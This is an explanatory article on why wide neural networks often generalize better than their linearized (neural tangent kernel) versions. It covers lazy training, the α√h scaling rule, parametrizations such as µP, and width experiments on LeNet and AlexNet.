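# Why wide neural networks can generalize better than their linearized versions

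## Linearized networks and the two meanings of "generalization gap"

A linearized neural network is the first-order Taylor approximation of an ordinary network around its random initial weights. Theorists study it because its training can be solved exactly, which is almost never true of an ordinary network. Under certain scalings, the two converge as the network grows wider. Yet wide ordinary networks often label new data far more accurately than their linearized versions, and the size of this difference is evidence about how much networks gain from learning their own internal representations of the data.

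### The network and its tangent

A neural network is a function $f(w,x)$. The input $x$ might be the pixels of a photograph, and the output is a score for each possible label. The network predicts the label with the highest score. The weights $w$, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Most networks compute in layers, where each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. Width is the number of units per layer, where a unit is a neuron in a fully connected layer and a channel in a convolutional layer (one that slides the same small filters across the whole image). Doubling the width of every layer (×2) roughly quadruples the number of weights.

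Training starts at random weights $w_0$ and changes them in small steps to lower a loss, which measures the error on a set of labelled examples. Training accuracy is the share of those examples that the trained network labels correctly, and test accuracy is the share it labels correctly among examples not used in training. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples, often with momentum (each step carries over part of the previous ones) and weight decay (a slight pull of all weights toward zero). A standard network is an ordinary nonlinear network trained this way from the default random weights.

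The linearized network keeps the same architecture and the same $w_0$ but swaps the function for

$$f_{\text{lin}}(w,x) = f(w_0,x) + (w-w_0)\cdot\nabla f(w_0,x).$$

The first term is the output before training. The difference $w-w_0$ lists how far each weight has moved from its initial value, and it is the only part of the formula that training changes. The gradient $\nabla f(w_0,x)$ also has one entry per weight, which measures how strongly the output on $x$ responds when that weight moves slightly away from its value in $w_0$. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. A network with ten outputs has ten such formulas, all sharing the same $w$.

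So the linearized network is a linear regression on a very long list of features of $x$, the entries of the gradient. *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Samarin, Roth and Belius, 2020) describes it as a random feature model because the random initialization fixes the features before training. The model is linear in the weights, in the sense that doubling $w-w_0$ doubles the change in output, but it is not linear in the input, because the gradient depends on $x$ through the nonlinear operations of the original network.

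A single neuron with one input, $f = a\cdot\max(0,\,bx+c)$, shows the restriction. Its output is zero on one side of $x=-c/b$ and a sloping line on the other. Ordinary training changes $a$, $b$ and $c$, so it can move this bend to reduce the error. The linearized neuron uses the gradient at the random starting values $(a_0,b_0,c_0)$. The entries of this gradient are $b_0x+c_0$, $a_0x$ and $a_0$ where the neuron is active ($b_0x+c_0>0$), and all three are zero elsewhere. The linearized neuron can therefore produce any straight line on the active side, but its switching point stays at $x=-c_0/b_0$. A linearized network with thousands of neurons has thousands of switching points, and training can reweight the pieces between them but cannot move the points.

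### From the linearized network to kernel regression

The tangent kernel, or NTK (neural tangent kernel), is the inner product of two such gradients:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla f(w_0,x)\cdot\nabla f(w_0,x').$$

The kernel $K(x,x')$ measures the similarity of two images by how much training on one changes the linearized network's prediction on the other. If a training step moves the weights along $\nabla f(w_0,x')$ to raise the output on $x'$, the linearized output on $x$ changes in proportion to $K(x,x')$.

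Under squared loss, the linearized network turns into a classical method. Take training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with targets $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and the loss $\tfrac12\sum_i (f_{\text{lin}}(w,x_i)-y_i)^2$. Its gradient with respect to $w$ is

$$\sum_i \big(f_{\text{lin}}(w,x_i)-y_i\big)\,\nabla f(w_0,x_i),$$

which is always some combination of the $n$ gradients at the training inputs. Gradient descent starts at $w_0$ and only ever adds such combinations, so at any time $w-w_0=\sum_i c_i\nabla f(w_0,x_i)$ for some numbers $c_i$. Putting this into the definition of $f_{\text{lin}}$ gives

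$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = f(w_0,x) + \sum_i c_i\,K(x,x_i).$$

The prediction on a new input no longer depends explicitly on the weights. It is the starting output plus a sum of the input's similarities to the training examples, with coefficients $c_i$. Fitting the training data perfectly means choosing the $c_i$ so that the prediction on every training input equals its target. If the matrix $\mathbf K$ with entries $K(x_i,x_j)$ is invertible, the solution is $c=\mathbf K^{-1}(y-f_0)$, where $f_0$ lists the starting outputs on the training inputs. This is kernel regression. When $\mathbf K$ has no inverse, for instance because there are more targets than weights, gradient descent with small enough steps still approaches the best least-squares fit that the fixed features allow. Adding a penalty on the distance from $w_0$ gives kernel ridge regression, which fits the training data less closely in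 exchange for smaller coefficients.

Under continuous gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the outputs on the training set at time $t$ also have a formula, $y+e^{-\eta \mathbf K t}(f_0-y)$, which *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) derives. The error along each eigenvector of $\mathbf K$ shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. Training therefore fits the parts of the labels along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues early, and may take impractically long to fit the parts along those with small eigenvalues.

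Cross-entropy, the more common loss for classification, reaches zero only as the scores go to infinity, so training on it never settles. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, explain that the weights then leave the lazy regime, in which they move so little relative to their size that the tangent kernel stays almost fixed and the network behaves like its linearized version. They prove that very wide networks stay in that regime if training penalizes distance from the starting weights or uses target labels that give every class some positive probability. Samarin and colleagues avoided this problem by training their classifiers on squared loss, with a target of one for the correct class and zero for the others.

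Authors use "the NTK" for several related models, and they do not give identical predictions at finite width:

- The linearized finite network is $f_{\text{lin}}$ for one particular draw of $w_0$, with the starting output $f(w_0,x)$ included.
- The empirical kernel is $K$ computed from the gradients of a finite network, so another random draw gives another kernel. Kernel regression with it matches the linearized network only if the starting output goes back in. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, drop that term, and note that their model is for this reason not quite a linearization.
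- The infinite-width kernel is the limit of the empirical kernel as all hidden layers grow. The randomness averages out. For a fully connected network the limit depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the variances of the starting weights and biases, and a recursion over the layers computes it without building any network.

All of them agree in the infinite-width limit, but for finite networks, Lee and colleagues found that the empirical kernel predicted the course of training better than the infinite-width kernel did. They attributed this to the relative size of two errors. In their measurements, the kernel of a width-$n$ network changed by order $1/n$ during training, but it differed from the infinite-width kernel at initialization by order $1/\sqrt n$, which is larger.

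### Why a linear model raised a question about deep learning

The tangent kernel comes from *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018). They showed that any network under gradient descent follows a kernel equation like the one above, but with a kernel that is random at the start and changes as the weights move. They then proved that at infinite width the kernel converges to a deterministic limit and stays constant throughout training. Lee and colleagues extended this result to the network's outputs, showing that with squared loss and a learning rate below a critical value, the outputs of a network of width $n$ stay within order $1/\sqrt n$ of the linearized outputs throughout training. They also trained a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, and its linearization, on the full CIFAR-10 set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The two tracked each other closely,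 and Lee and colleagues suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks might be operating in the linearized regime.

If that were right in general, the success of deep learning would owe little to what networks learn internally, because the features would be random and fixed and training would only choose how to weight them. Samarin and colleagues later pointed out a weakness in the residual-network experiment. The nonlinear network seems to have stopped training somewhat below 80% training accuracy, and a difference in test accuracy between the two networks appeared to open toward the end.

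Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) argued in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that near-linear, or "lazy", training comes from an often implicit choice of scale. They argued that almost any model whose initial output is near zero will train this way if its output is multiplied by a large enough constant. Convolutional networks for image recognition lost accuracy when trained this way, so they thought it unlikely that lazy training explains the successes of neural networks on hard tasks. This leaves a puzzle, because width should make a network behave like its linearization, which seems to make it worse.

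The linearized network lacks feature learning, which is change during training in the network's internal representation of its inputs, and so in its tangent kernel. Researchers still dispute the exact definition. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give a minimum requirement that they think everyone accepts, which is that the network's activations for a given example must differ from their values at the start of training. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) give a definition based on the kernel. They treat the gradients at the current weights as the features, and say a network learns features if its empirical kernel moves a definite distance from where it began and stays away. Neither definition requires the change to be an improvement. The linearized network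 does not learn features under the kernel definition at any width, because its gradients are always evaluated at $w_0$.

### One network, two gaps

The claim that a network "generalizes better" than its linearization is ambiguous because papers use "generalization gap" for two different quantities. A small 2020 experiment by Samarin and colleagues illustrates the difference. They trained LeNet, an early convolutional network with about 60,000 weights, and its linearization on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes through the data, using squared loss, momentum and weight decay.

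| LeNet at standard width, CIFAR-10 | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Train–test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | about 92% | 62.5% | about 30 points |
| Linearized network | 42.9% | 42.3% | 0.6 points |

These were single runs, and Samarin and colleagues tuned the settings mainly for the standard network, but neither fact is likely to explain much of a difference this large. Raising the linearized network's learning rate tenfold improved its accuracy by only 0.2 points.

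The train–test gap, the usual meaning of "generalization gap" in learning theory, is a model's training accuracy minus its test accuracy. By this measure the linearized LeNet does much better, since it is almost exactly as accurate on new photographs as on the ones it trained on. But a classifier that guesses at random among ten equally common classes also has a train–test gap of about zero, at 10% accuracy. A small train–test gap means that training accuracy is close to test accuracy, and both may be low. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) compares several methods on image textures. Smaller train–test gaps generally went with higher test accuracy, but on three datasets stronger weight decay kept the gap small while lowering test accuracy.

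The linearization gap is the standard network's test accuracy minus its linearized version's, here 62.5 − 42.3 = 20.2 points. Samarin and colleagues put this number in a column headed "Generalization gap", which readers could mistake for the difference between training and test accuracy. Other papers use less confusing names. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, call it the "non-linear advantage", and *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) uses "nonlinear advantage" for the corresponding reduction in error. Göring and colleagues define a "feature learning gap" as the test error of kernel regression minus that of the network, at a given number of training examples. The linearization gap can be negative, since Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues constructed tasks on which the linearized version does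 better.

The claim that wide networks generalize better than their linearized versions concerns the linearization gap. It means that the wide networks have higher test accuracy, though their train–test gap can be much larger.

Test accuracy is training accuracy minus the train–test gap, so the standard LeNet's lead over its linearization in test accuracy equals its lead in training accuracy minus its extra train–test gap. Its training accuracy is about 49 points higher and its train–test gap is about 29 points larger, which leaves a 20-point lead in test accuracy. The linearized LeNet's main problem therefore seems to be that it could barely fit the training data, rather than that it learned the wrong patterns from it. This is unsurprising, since it has only 60,000 weights to fit 500,000 targets (ten outputs for each of 50,000 images). Widening the network adds weights and makes the linear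 approximation more accurate, and both effects should shrink the linearization gap. The gap did shrink, but at ×60 width LeNet still led its linearization by about 13 points on CIFAR-10.

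## Why greater width should close the gap, and what keeps it open

The prediction that a wide enough network matches its linearization rests on a short calculation of how far each weight has to move to fit the data. Ordinary training differs from the setup assumed in that calculation in several ways, most of which make the weights move further than calculated.

### How far each weight has to move

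Take a network with one scalar input $x$, one hidden layer of $h$ neurons, and one output. From here on, $h$ is the width and $n$ is the number of training examples.

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt h}\sum_{j=1}^{h} a_j\,\varphi(b_j x)$$

Here $\varphi$ is a smooth nonlinear function, and the weights $a_j$ and $b_j$ start as independent random draws with mean 0 and variance 1. Each neuron contributes a term of order 1 with a random sign. The sum of $h$ such terms typically has size $\sqrt h$, so the factor $1/\sqrt h$ keeps the initial output at order 1 at any width.

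The gradient has two entries per neuron:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}=\frac{\varphi(b_jx)}{\sqrt h},\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}=\frac{a_j\,\varphi'(b_jx)\,x}{\sqrt h}.$$

Both derivatives are of order $1/\sqrt h$, so changing any single weight has only a small effect on a wide network's output. The tangent kernel of an input with itself, $K(x,x)$, is the sum of the squares of these derivatives over all the weights. The sum has $2h$ terms of order $1/h$, so $K(x,x)$ is of order 1 at any width.

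Now suppose that training has to change the output on $x$ by an amount $\Delta$. Gradient descent on this one example moves the weights along the gradient, and in the linear approximation the displacement that does the job is

$$w-w_0=\frac{\Delta}{K(x,x)}\,\nabla f(w_0,x).$$

The length of this displacement is $|\Delta|/\sqrt{K(x,x)}$, which does not depend on the width. But it is spread over $2h$ weights, so each one moves by only about $\Delta/\sqrt h$. Together they still change the output by $\Delta$, because each weight contributes its gradient entry times its movement, which is of order $1/h$, and all $2h$ contributions have the same sign. With $\Delta$ around 1, a typical weight moves by about a tenth of its starting size at $h=100$ and a hundredth at $h=10{,}000$.

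The small movement also keeps the kernel nearly constant. The gradient entries of neuron $j$ depend only on $a_j$ and $b_j$. If these two weights move by a fraction $1/\sqrt h$, the entries change by a similar fraction. The kernel is a sum of products of these entries, so it can change by a fraction of at most about $1/\sqrt h$. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel does not change, and the network and its linearization make the same predictions.

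This estimate assumes the worst case, in which the changes in all neurons push the kernel in the same direction. In this network, the changes mostly cancel. To raise the output, training has to increase $\varphi(b_jx)$ in neurons with a positive output weight $a_j$ and decrease it in neurons with a negative one, so about half the neurons push the kernel up and half push it down. The net change is smaller than the worst case by another factor of $1/\sqrt h$, which makes it of order $1/h$.

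### How quickly the kernel stops changing

Published rates differ, partly because some are upper bounds and some are measurements. Lee and colleagues proved only that the change is at most of order $1/\sqrt h$, but they measured a rate of about $1/h$ in networks with three hidden layers trained on 128 handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. Plenk and colleagues use a bound of $(\log h)^c/\sqrt h$ on how fast the gradient can change as the weights move. The logarithm enters because the largest of $h$ random output weights grows slowly with $h$. In the two-layer network above, the bound becomes $\sqrt{\log h}/\sqrt h$.

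According to the summary in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023), perturbative calculations, which treat a finite network as a small correction to the infinite one, give a change proportional to $1/h$. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020) measured a change proportional to $1/\sqrt h$ with the network's output scale held fixed.

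| Change in the kernel or gradient during training | Order | $h=100$ | $h=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, Lee and colleagues | $1/\sqrt h$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Upper bound for two layers, Plenk and colleagues | $\sqrt{\log h}/\sqrt h$ | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Measurement, Geiger and colleagues | $1/\sqrt h$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Measurement, Lee and colleagues, and perturbative theory | about $1/h$ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

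The numbers were calculated with every unknown constant set to 1, so only the comparison within a row means much. Making the network 100 times wider shrinks the change by a factor of 7, 10 or 100, depending on the rate.

The two measurements are hard to reconcile exactly. One plausible reason is that Geiger and colleagues trained on 10,000 images rather than 128, and the faster rate may appear only when the network is wide compared with its training set. They saw something similar in the variation between networks with different random starts, which in the lazy regime decayed with width as expected only after they cut the training set to 1,000 images.

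### The output scale and the α√h rule

Width alone does not decide how far the weights move. Geiger and colleagues trained the model

$$F(x)=\alpha\,\big[f(w,x)-f(w_0,x)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the output scale. Subtracting the starting output matters when $\alpha$ is large, because training did not converge without it. To fit targets of order 1, the inner network $f$ now has to change by only $1/\alpha$, so each weight has to move by about $1/(\alpha\sqrt h)$. The product $\alpha\sqrt h$ is therefore roughly a weight's starting size divided by the distance it has to travel.

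If $\alpha\sqrt h$ is much larger than 1, the weights barely move and training is lazy. If it is around 1 or below, a weight has to move by about its own size or more, so the linear approximation fails and the kernel changes substantially. With $\alpha=1$, $\alpha\sqrt h$ is 10 at $h=100$ and 100 at $h=10{,}000$, so widening the network makes training lazier. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1 at the larger width brings $\alpha\sqrt h$ back to 10. Setting $\alpha=1/\sqrt h$, called the mean-field scaling, keeps it at 1 for every width and changes the network's prefactor from $1/\sqrt h$ to $1/h$.

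Geiger and colleagues give a second, heuristic argument based on time scales. Lazy training fits the data in a time that does not depend on width, while the hidden activations take a time of about $\alpha\sqrt h$ to change by order 1. So when $\alpha\sqrt h$ is large, training finishes before the activations change much, and when it is small, they start to change while the network is still far from fitting the data.

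Their experiments support the rule. They trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers to sort small photographs of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) into two groups, at several widths and with values of $\alpha$ spanning eleven orders of magnitude. The relative change in the kernel followed a different curve for each width when plotted against $\alpha$, but the curves coincided when plotted against $\alpha\sqrt h$. The change was proportional to $1/(\alpha\sqrt h)$ on the lazy side and became as large as the kernel at the crossover. For ReLU, the function $\max(0,\cdot)$ that many practical networks use, they also found an intermediate range in which the change fell only as $1/\sqrt\alpha$.

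The test-error curves collapsed too, but only after Geiger and colleagues shifted and stretched each one. This is evidence that the transition happens at the same $\alpha\sqrt h$ for every width, though not that the errors are equal. The test error settled at the value for a frozen kernel only once $\alpha\sqrt h$ reached about 1,000. With $\alpha=1$, that would take a million neurons per layer. A network can be very wide by practical standards and still be some way from the limit. (Which regime gave the lower error depended on the architecture and the data.)

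Simon and colleagues show the same contrast in a network of 200 neurons trained to imitate a "teacher" network of three. Their prefactor is $\alpha/h$, so their $\alpha$ corresponds to $\alpha\sqrt h$ here. At $\alpha=0.1$ the neurons' input weights grew and clustered around the teacher's three directions, whereas at $\alpha=30$ they hardly moved, even though the loss went down.

### What happens to features at infinite width

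A parametrization is a rule for how a network's initial weights, internal multipliers and learning rate change with its width $h$. Yang and Hu (2020) worked out the infinite-width limits of a family of parametrizations in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*.

The standard parametrization, the default in common software, initializes hidden and output weights with variance $1/h$ and uses no multipliers. The forward pass looks the same as in the NTK parametrization, which multiplies weights of variance 1 by $1/\sqrt h$, but the gradients have different sizes, so the same learning rate has a different effect. Yang and Hu illustrate this with a network of two hidden layers and no nonlinearity. One gradient step on the middle weight matrix changes the output by an amount proportional to the learning rate times $h$. If the width grows from 100 to 10,000 at a fixed learning rate,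 the first step changes the output a hundred times as much, and training eventually diverges. The learning rate therefore has to shrink as $1/h$, and then the hidden activations change by only about $1/\sqrt h$. Yang and Hu checked this with ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, where the largest usable learning rate fell in proportion to $1/h$.

Their alternative, the maximal update parametrization (µP), changes the standard one in two ways. It divides the output by an extra $\sqrt h$, which allows a learning rate that does not depend on width and lets the later hidden layers change by order 1. The first layer would still hardly move, so µP also multiplies its updates by $h$. Every layer then moves as much as it can without the activations or outputs blowing up. With one hidden layer, µP is equivalent to the mean-field scaling.

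| Parametrization | Learning rate as width grows | Change in hidden activations | Infinite-width limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | must shrink as $1/h$ | order $1/\sqrt h$ | fixed kernel, no feature learning |
| NTK | constant | order $1/\sqrt h$ | fixed kernel, no feature learning |
| Maximal update | constant | order 1 | feature learning |

Yang and Hu proved that every stable, nontrivial parametrization in their family either learns features at infinite width or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. They call a parametrization stable if its activations and outputs stay bounded as the width grows, and nontrivial if training changes the output in the infinite-width limit. They assign each parametrization an exponent $r$ such that training changes the last hidden layer's activations by order $h^{-r}$ at width $h$. Stability requires $r\ge 0$. The network learns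 features if $r=0$ and follows a fixed kernel if $r>0$. The standard and NTK parametrizations both have $r=\tfrac12$.

The reason is the nonlinear function $\varphi$. If activations change by a vanishing amount, $\varphi$ acts on the change almost linearly, and the output responds in proportion to the learning rate, as a kernel method requires. If they change by order 1, the curvature of $\varphi$ breaks this proportionality. The theorem requires $\varphi$ to be nonlinear, because a linear network with one hidden layer that trains only its first layer changes its features and still follows a fixed kernel. The theorem also implies that a natural intermediate model, such as a network that keeps the second-order terms of its Taylor expansion, cannot be the infinite-width limit of any parametrization in the family.

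The theorem covers fully connected networks with tanh or a smooth version of ReLU, trained by stochastic gradient descent for a number of steps that stays fixed as the width grows. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the dichotomy to adaptive optimizers, which rescale each weight's step using its past gradients. For these optimizers, the alternative to feature learning is an "operator regime", a nonlinear counterpart of the fixed kernel.

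The effect of width is more complicated when the problem grows along with the model. Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, studied a model that fits a large array of numbers with a sum of $H$ simple products, where $H$ plays the role of width. They found a fixed-kernel regime, mean-field regimes and one in which the starting weights are so large that the model spends most of training shrinking toward zero. The regime depends on how $H$, the size of the array and the starting weights scale together. A symmetric version of the model has no fixed-kernel limit. They describe a complete classification of regimes for neural networks as an open problem.

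Whether width closes the linearization gap depends on the parametrization. According to Simon and colleagues, researchers now widely accept that infinitely wide networks can learn features. Under the standard parametrization, the gap should close in the infinite-width limit, provided the learning rate shrinks as it must. But Yang and Hu point out that this does not contradict the feature learning observed in standard networks of finite width, which are the networks people train.

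### What breaks the equivalence in ordinary training

**Learning rates above the critical value.** Under squared loss, one full gradient step multiplies the linearized network's error along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the eigenvalue. With $\lambda=100$ and $\eta=0.03$ the factor is $-2$, so the error flips sign and doubles at every step. The linearized network cannot recover, because its eigenvalues never change. This is why the theorem of Lee and colleagues requires a learning rate below

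$$\eta_{\text{critical}}=\frac{2}{\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max}},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel.

An ordinary network can survive a larger learning rate because the growing error moves the weights far enough to change the kernel. Greater width delays this only slightly. By the calculation above, weight movement has to grow by a factor of about $\sqrt h$ before the features change. If the error doubles at every step, this takes about 3 steps at $h=100$ and 7 at $h=10{,}000$. Yang and Hu mention a toy model that leaves the kernel regime in this way, after a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the width. This is consistent with their theorem, which holds the number of steps fixed.

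A learning rate that is safe at the start of training can also become critical later. Huang and Deng (2026) review evidence in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that under full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness of the loss (the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives) rises until it reaches $2/\eta$ and then stays near it. Theorists attribute this stabilization to the cubic terms in the Taylor expansion of the loss. A linearized network under squared loss has no cubic terms, so its sharpness is constant. In an ordinary network, the noise from small batches usually keeps the sharpness somewhat below $2/\eta$, but the sharpness can still change.

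**Weight decay toward zero.** The calculation assumed that weights move only as far as needed to fit the data. Ordinary weight decay also shrinks the starting weights, by an amount that doesn't depend on width. With a typical learning rate of 0.1 and decay strength of 0.0005, decay multiplies every weight by $1-0.00005$ at each step. After 100 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128, or about 39,000 steps, a weight that nothing else acts on has fallen to about 14% of its starting value. The loss gradient counteracts this only in the directions that affect the training outputs, and a wide network has many other directions. The ordinary network's gradients change along with its weights, while the linearized network keeps the features it had at $w_0$.

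Plenk and colleagues keep networks lazy with the opposite kind of penalty, which pulls the weights back to $w_0$ rather than to zero. Simon and colleagues describe the limit of very weak decay and very long training, in which the network first fits the data and then shrinks its weights while the loss stays at its final value. That solution need not be near $w_0$, so the kernel should change, but the argument does not give the size of the effect on accuracy.

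**Cross-entropy loss over long training.** With two classes and one score, cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin by which the score favours the correct class. Reaching a loss of 0.01 takes a margin of about 4.6, and reaching one in a million takes about 14. The weights keep moving as the margin grows, until even a wide network leaves the lazy regime. Lee and colleagues saw the start of this on the full MNIST set of handwritten digits, where the error between the network and its linearization became much worse late in training if the two had already drifted apart before the scores began to grow steadily.

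Plenk and colleagues identified two conditions in 2026 that each keep the difference between the network and its linearization below a constant times $(\log h)^c/\sqrt h$ throughout training. One is a penalty on distance from $w_0$, and the other is softening the targets to leave every class some probability. Softened targets work because they make the best score finite. With targets of 0.95 and 0.05, for example, the best margin is about 2.9.

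They tested the conditions with a four-layer network that separated odd from even MNIST digits. With ordinary labels, the kernel diverged. With softened labels, it converged, but to values far from its initial ones. They expected this because the theorem requires greater width as the targets approach 0 and 1. With a penalty strength of 0.01, the kernel stayed almost constant even at fairly low width. The result concerns the kernel of the raw scores. If the final step that turns scores into probabilities counts as part of the network, the kernel changes during training even under these conditions.

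**Too little width for the number of examples.** The calculation above fitted a single example. For $n$ examples, let $r_i$ be the part of the required output change that lies along the $i$-th eigenvector of the kernel matrix. The smallest displacement that fits them all has squared length

$$\|w-w_0\|^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

If the examples have nearly unrelated gradients, this sum grows in proportion to $n$, and the bound on the relative change in the kernel becomes about $\sqrt{n/h}$ instead of $1/\sqrt h$. For 50,000 examples and a width of 1,000, the bound is about 7, which is too large to guarantee that the kernel stays nearly constant. The true change may be much smaller, especially if the labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, which the network can fit with small weight changes. But the theory guarantees lazy training only when the width is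 large compared with the number of examples, and ordinary networks don't meet that condition.

Lee and colleagues found that the difference between a network and its linearization grew with the size of the training set and shrank with width. Several of their closest matches used 128 or 256 examples and widths of 2,048 or 8,192. Their match on the full CIFAR-10 set is weaker evidence because that network seems not to have fully fit its training data. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a new task) is close to linear. This would fit the same account if the model needs only small changes to learn the new task, but the linearization there is around trained weights, not random ones.

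### Do feature-learning networks agree across widths?

If a µP network approaches a feature-learning limit, its kernel keeps changing by a similar amount at every width, so there is no reason to expect the gap between the network and its linearization to close. Vyas and colleagues tested whether networks of realistic width behave as if they were near this limit. They trained µP networks of many widths in the same way and compared their losses, scores on individual test inputs and internal representations, using the widest network as a stand-in for the infinite one.

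In most runs the networks saw little or no repeated data. For an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-5m, a five-million-image version of CIFAR-10, widths as small as 128 gave nearly the same results as much larger ones throughout one pass through the data. On ImageNet, a harder set of about a million photographs, widths near 512 gave results close to those of much larger ones for four passes with heavily altered copies of the images. For transformers, the architecture behind language models, similar agreement over one pass through the Wikitext-103 text collection required widths of around 4,000. All of these widths are within the range used in practice.

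Networks of different widths were also similar in what they had learned. On CIFAR-5m, the inputs to the neurons in the last block followed a bell curve before training. After training, they followed a clearly different distribution, which had almost the same shape at every width.

Other parametrizations did not show this consistency. Vyas and colleagues trained four-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 under µP and under the NTK parametrization, set up so that the two coincided at width 128. Under the NTK parametrization, wider networks were closer to their linearized limit, and they trained more slowly, reached worse test error, and had kernels that matched the task less well. Under µP, wider networks trained slightly faster. In the standard parametrization with a fixed learning rate, the widest transformers failed to learn, as the $1/h$ rule for the learning rate would suggest.

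The agreement under µP weakened during training on ImageNet and Wikitext-103. Narrower networks fell behind as training went on, so the width needed to approximate the infinitely wide network grows with training time. The final loss followed a power law in width very closely, but the exponents differed between tasks and were far from the value of 1 that perturbative theory predicts. Vyas and colleagues caution that their results apply to a fixed training time and do not cover limits in which time and width grow together.

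Agreement between widths was weakest when the networks went through the same data many times, as they do in most comparisons with linearized networks. On 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m, the test loss nearly converged with width, but the training loss did not, even for the widest networks. On 50,000 images with half the labels corrupted, test results also differed between widths, and averaging the outputs of several narrower networks sometimes gave better predictions than averaging those of several wider ones.

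## Measured accuracy as width grows

When greater width closes the linearization gap, the standard network and its linearization both reach the accuracy of the same infinite-width kernel. Theory is much less informative about how the gap closes. The linearized network might improve, or the standard network might get worse. The gap might also remain large at any width that fits in memory. Experiments published between 2018 and 2023 include examples of all three outcomes.

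### LeNet and AlexNet

Samarin and colleagues widened two convolutional networks, LeNet up to ×60 and AlexNet up to ×4, and compared every version with its own linearization. Memory limited the widths because the number of weights grows with the square of the width. LeNet has 60,000 weights at its original width and about 200 million at ×60, while AlexNet has 60 million at its original width and nearly a billion at ×4.

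Samarin and colleagues trained LeNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and AlexNet on ImageNet photographs of ten kinds of snake, with 1,300 training and 50 test photographs of each. They chose similar classes to make the task hard. They used only ten because a linearized network requires a separate gradient for every output on every example, which would be very slow to compute for ImageNet's thousand classes.

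Samarin and colleagues trained the networks with common settings, using batches of 32 images, momentum, light weight decay, default starting weights and 100 passes through the data. They departed from common practice only by using squared loss and, for AlexNet, leaving out dropout (which randomly silences neurons during training). Neither change seems to have hurt the standard network, because AlexNet did about as well on the snakes with squared loss as with cross-entropy. They searched for the best learning rate for each standard network at each width. Every number below comes from a single run.

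| Network | Dataset | Standard, test accuracy (%) | Linearized, test accuracy (%) | Linearization gap (points) | Linearized error ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 99.2 | 93.2 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| LeNet ×60 | MNIST | 99.4 | 98.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 62.5 | 42.3 | 20.2 | 1.5 |
| LeNet ×60 | CIFAR-10 | 78.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 1.6 |
| AlexNet | ten snake classes | 53.8 | 35.2 | 18.6 | 1.4 |
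| AlexNet ×4 | ten snake classes | 57.0 | 39.2 | 17.8 | 1.4 |

On MNIST, widening the networks closed most of the accuracy gap. At the original width, the linearized network was about as accurate as logistic regression on the raw pixels, which has no hidden layers. At 60 times that width, it had gained 5.7 points, while the standard network, which had little room to improve, had gained 0.2. Samarin and colleagues conclude that feature learning is not very significant for MNIST at this width. But the linearized network still made about 110 mistakes on the 10,000 test digits, against about 60 for the standard network. That difference is too large to come from the choice of test digits, though the variation between random starts is unknown because each network was run only once.

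On CIFAR-10, widening LeNet to 60 times its original width raised the linearized network's accuracy by 23 points and the standard network's by 16, so the gap narrowed by 7 points. But the ratio of their error rates did not fall. The linearized network made about 1.5 times as many errors as the standard one at the original width, and about 1.6 times as many at ×60. Both error rates fell by roughly the same proportion, so the networks converged less than the shrinking gap suggests.

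The AlexNet gap hardly changed with width once the linearized network was tuned separately. When it trained with the standard network's settings, the gap fell from about 25 points at the original width to about 21 at ×4, which alone would have suggested that width was closing the gap. Samarin and colleagues then raised the linearized network's learning rate tenfold and cut its weight decay to a tenth, which improved its accuracy and brought the gap to about 18 points at both widths. After this tuning, the standard network's lead on the 500-photograph test set went from 93 photographs to 89, and chance alone could produce a change of that size.

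A learning rate above the critical value probably does not explain the remaining gap on CIFAR-10, because the linearized LeNet trained stably at the same rate as the standard one at every width. Samarin and colleagues could not rule out that a much smaller learning rate would narrow the gap, but they thought feature learning was the main reason for it. They also thought the AlexNet gap was unlikely to close even at infinite width.

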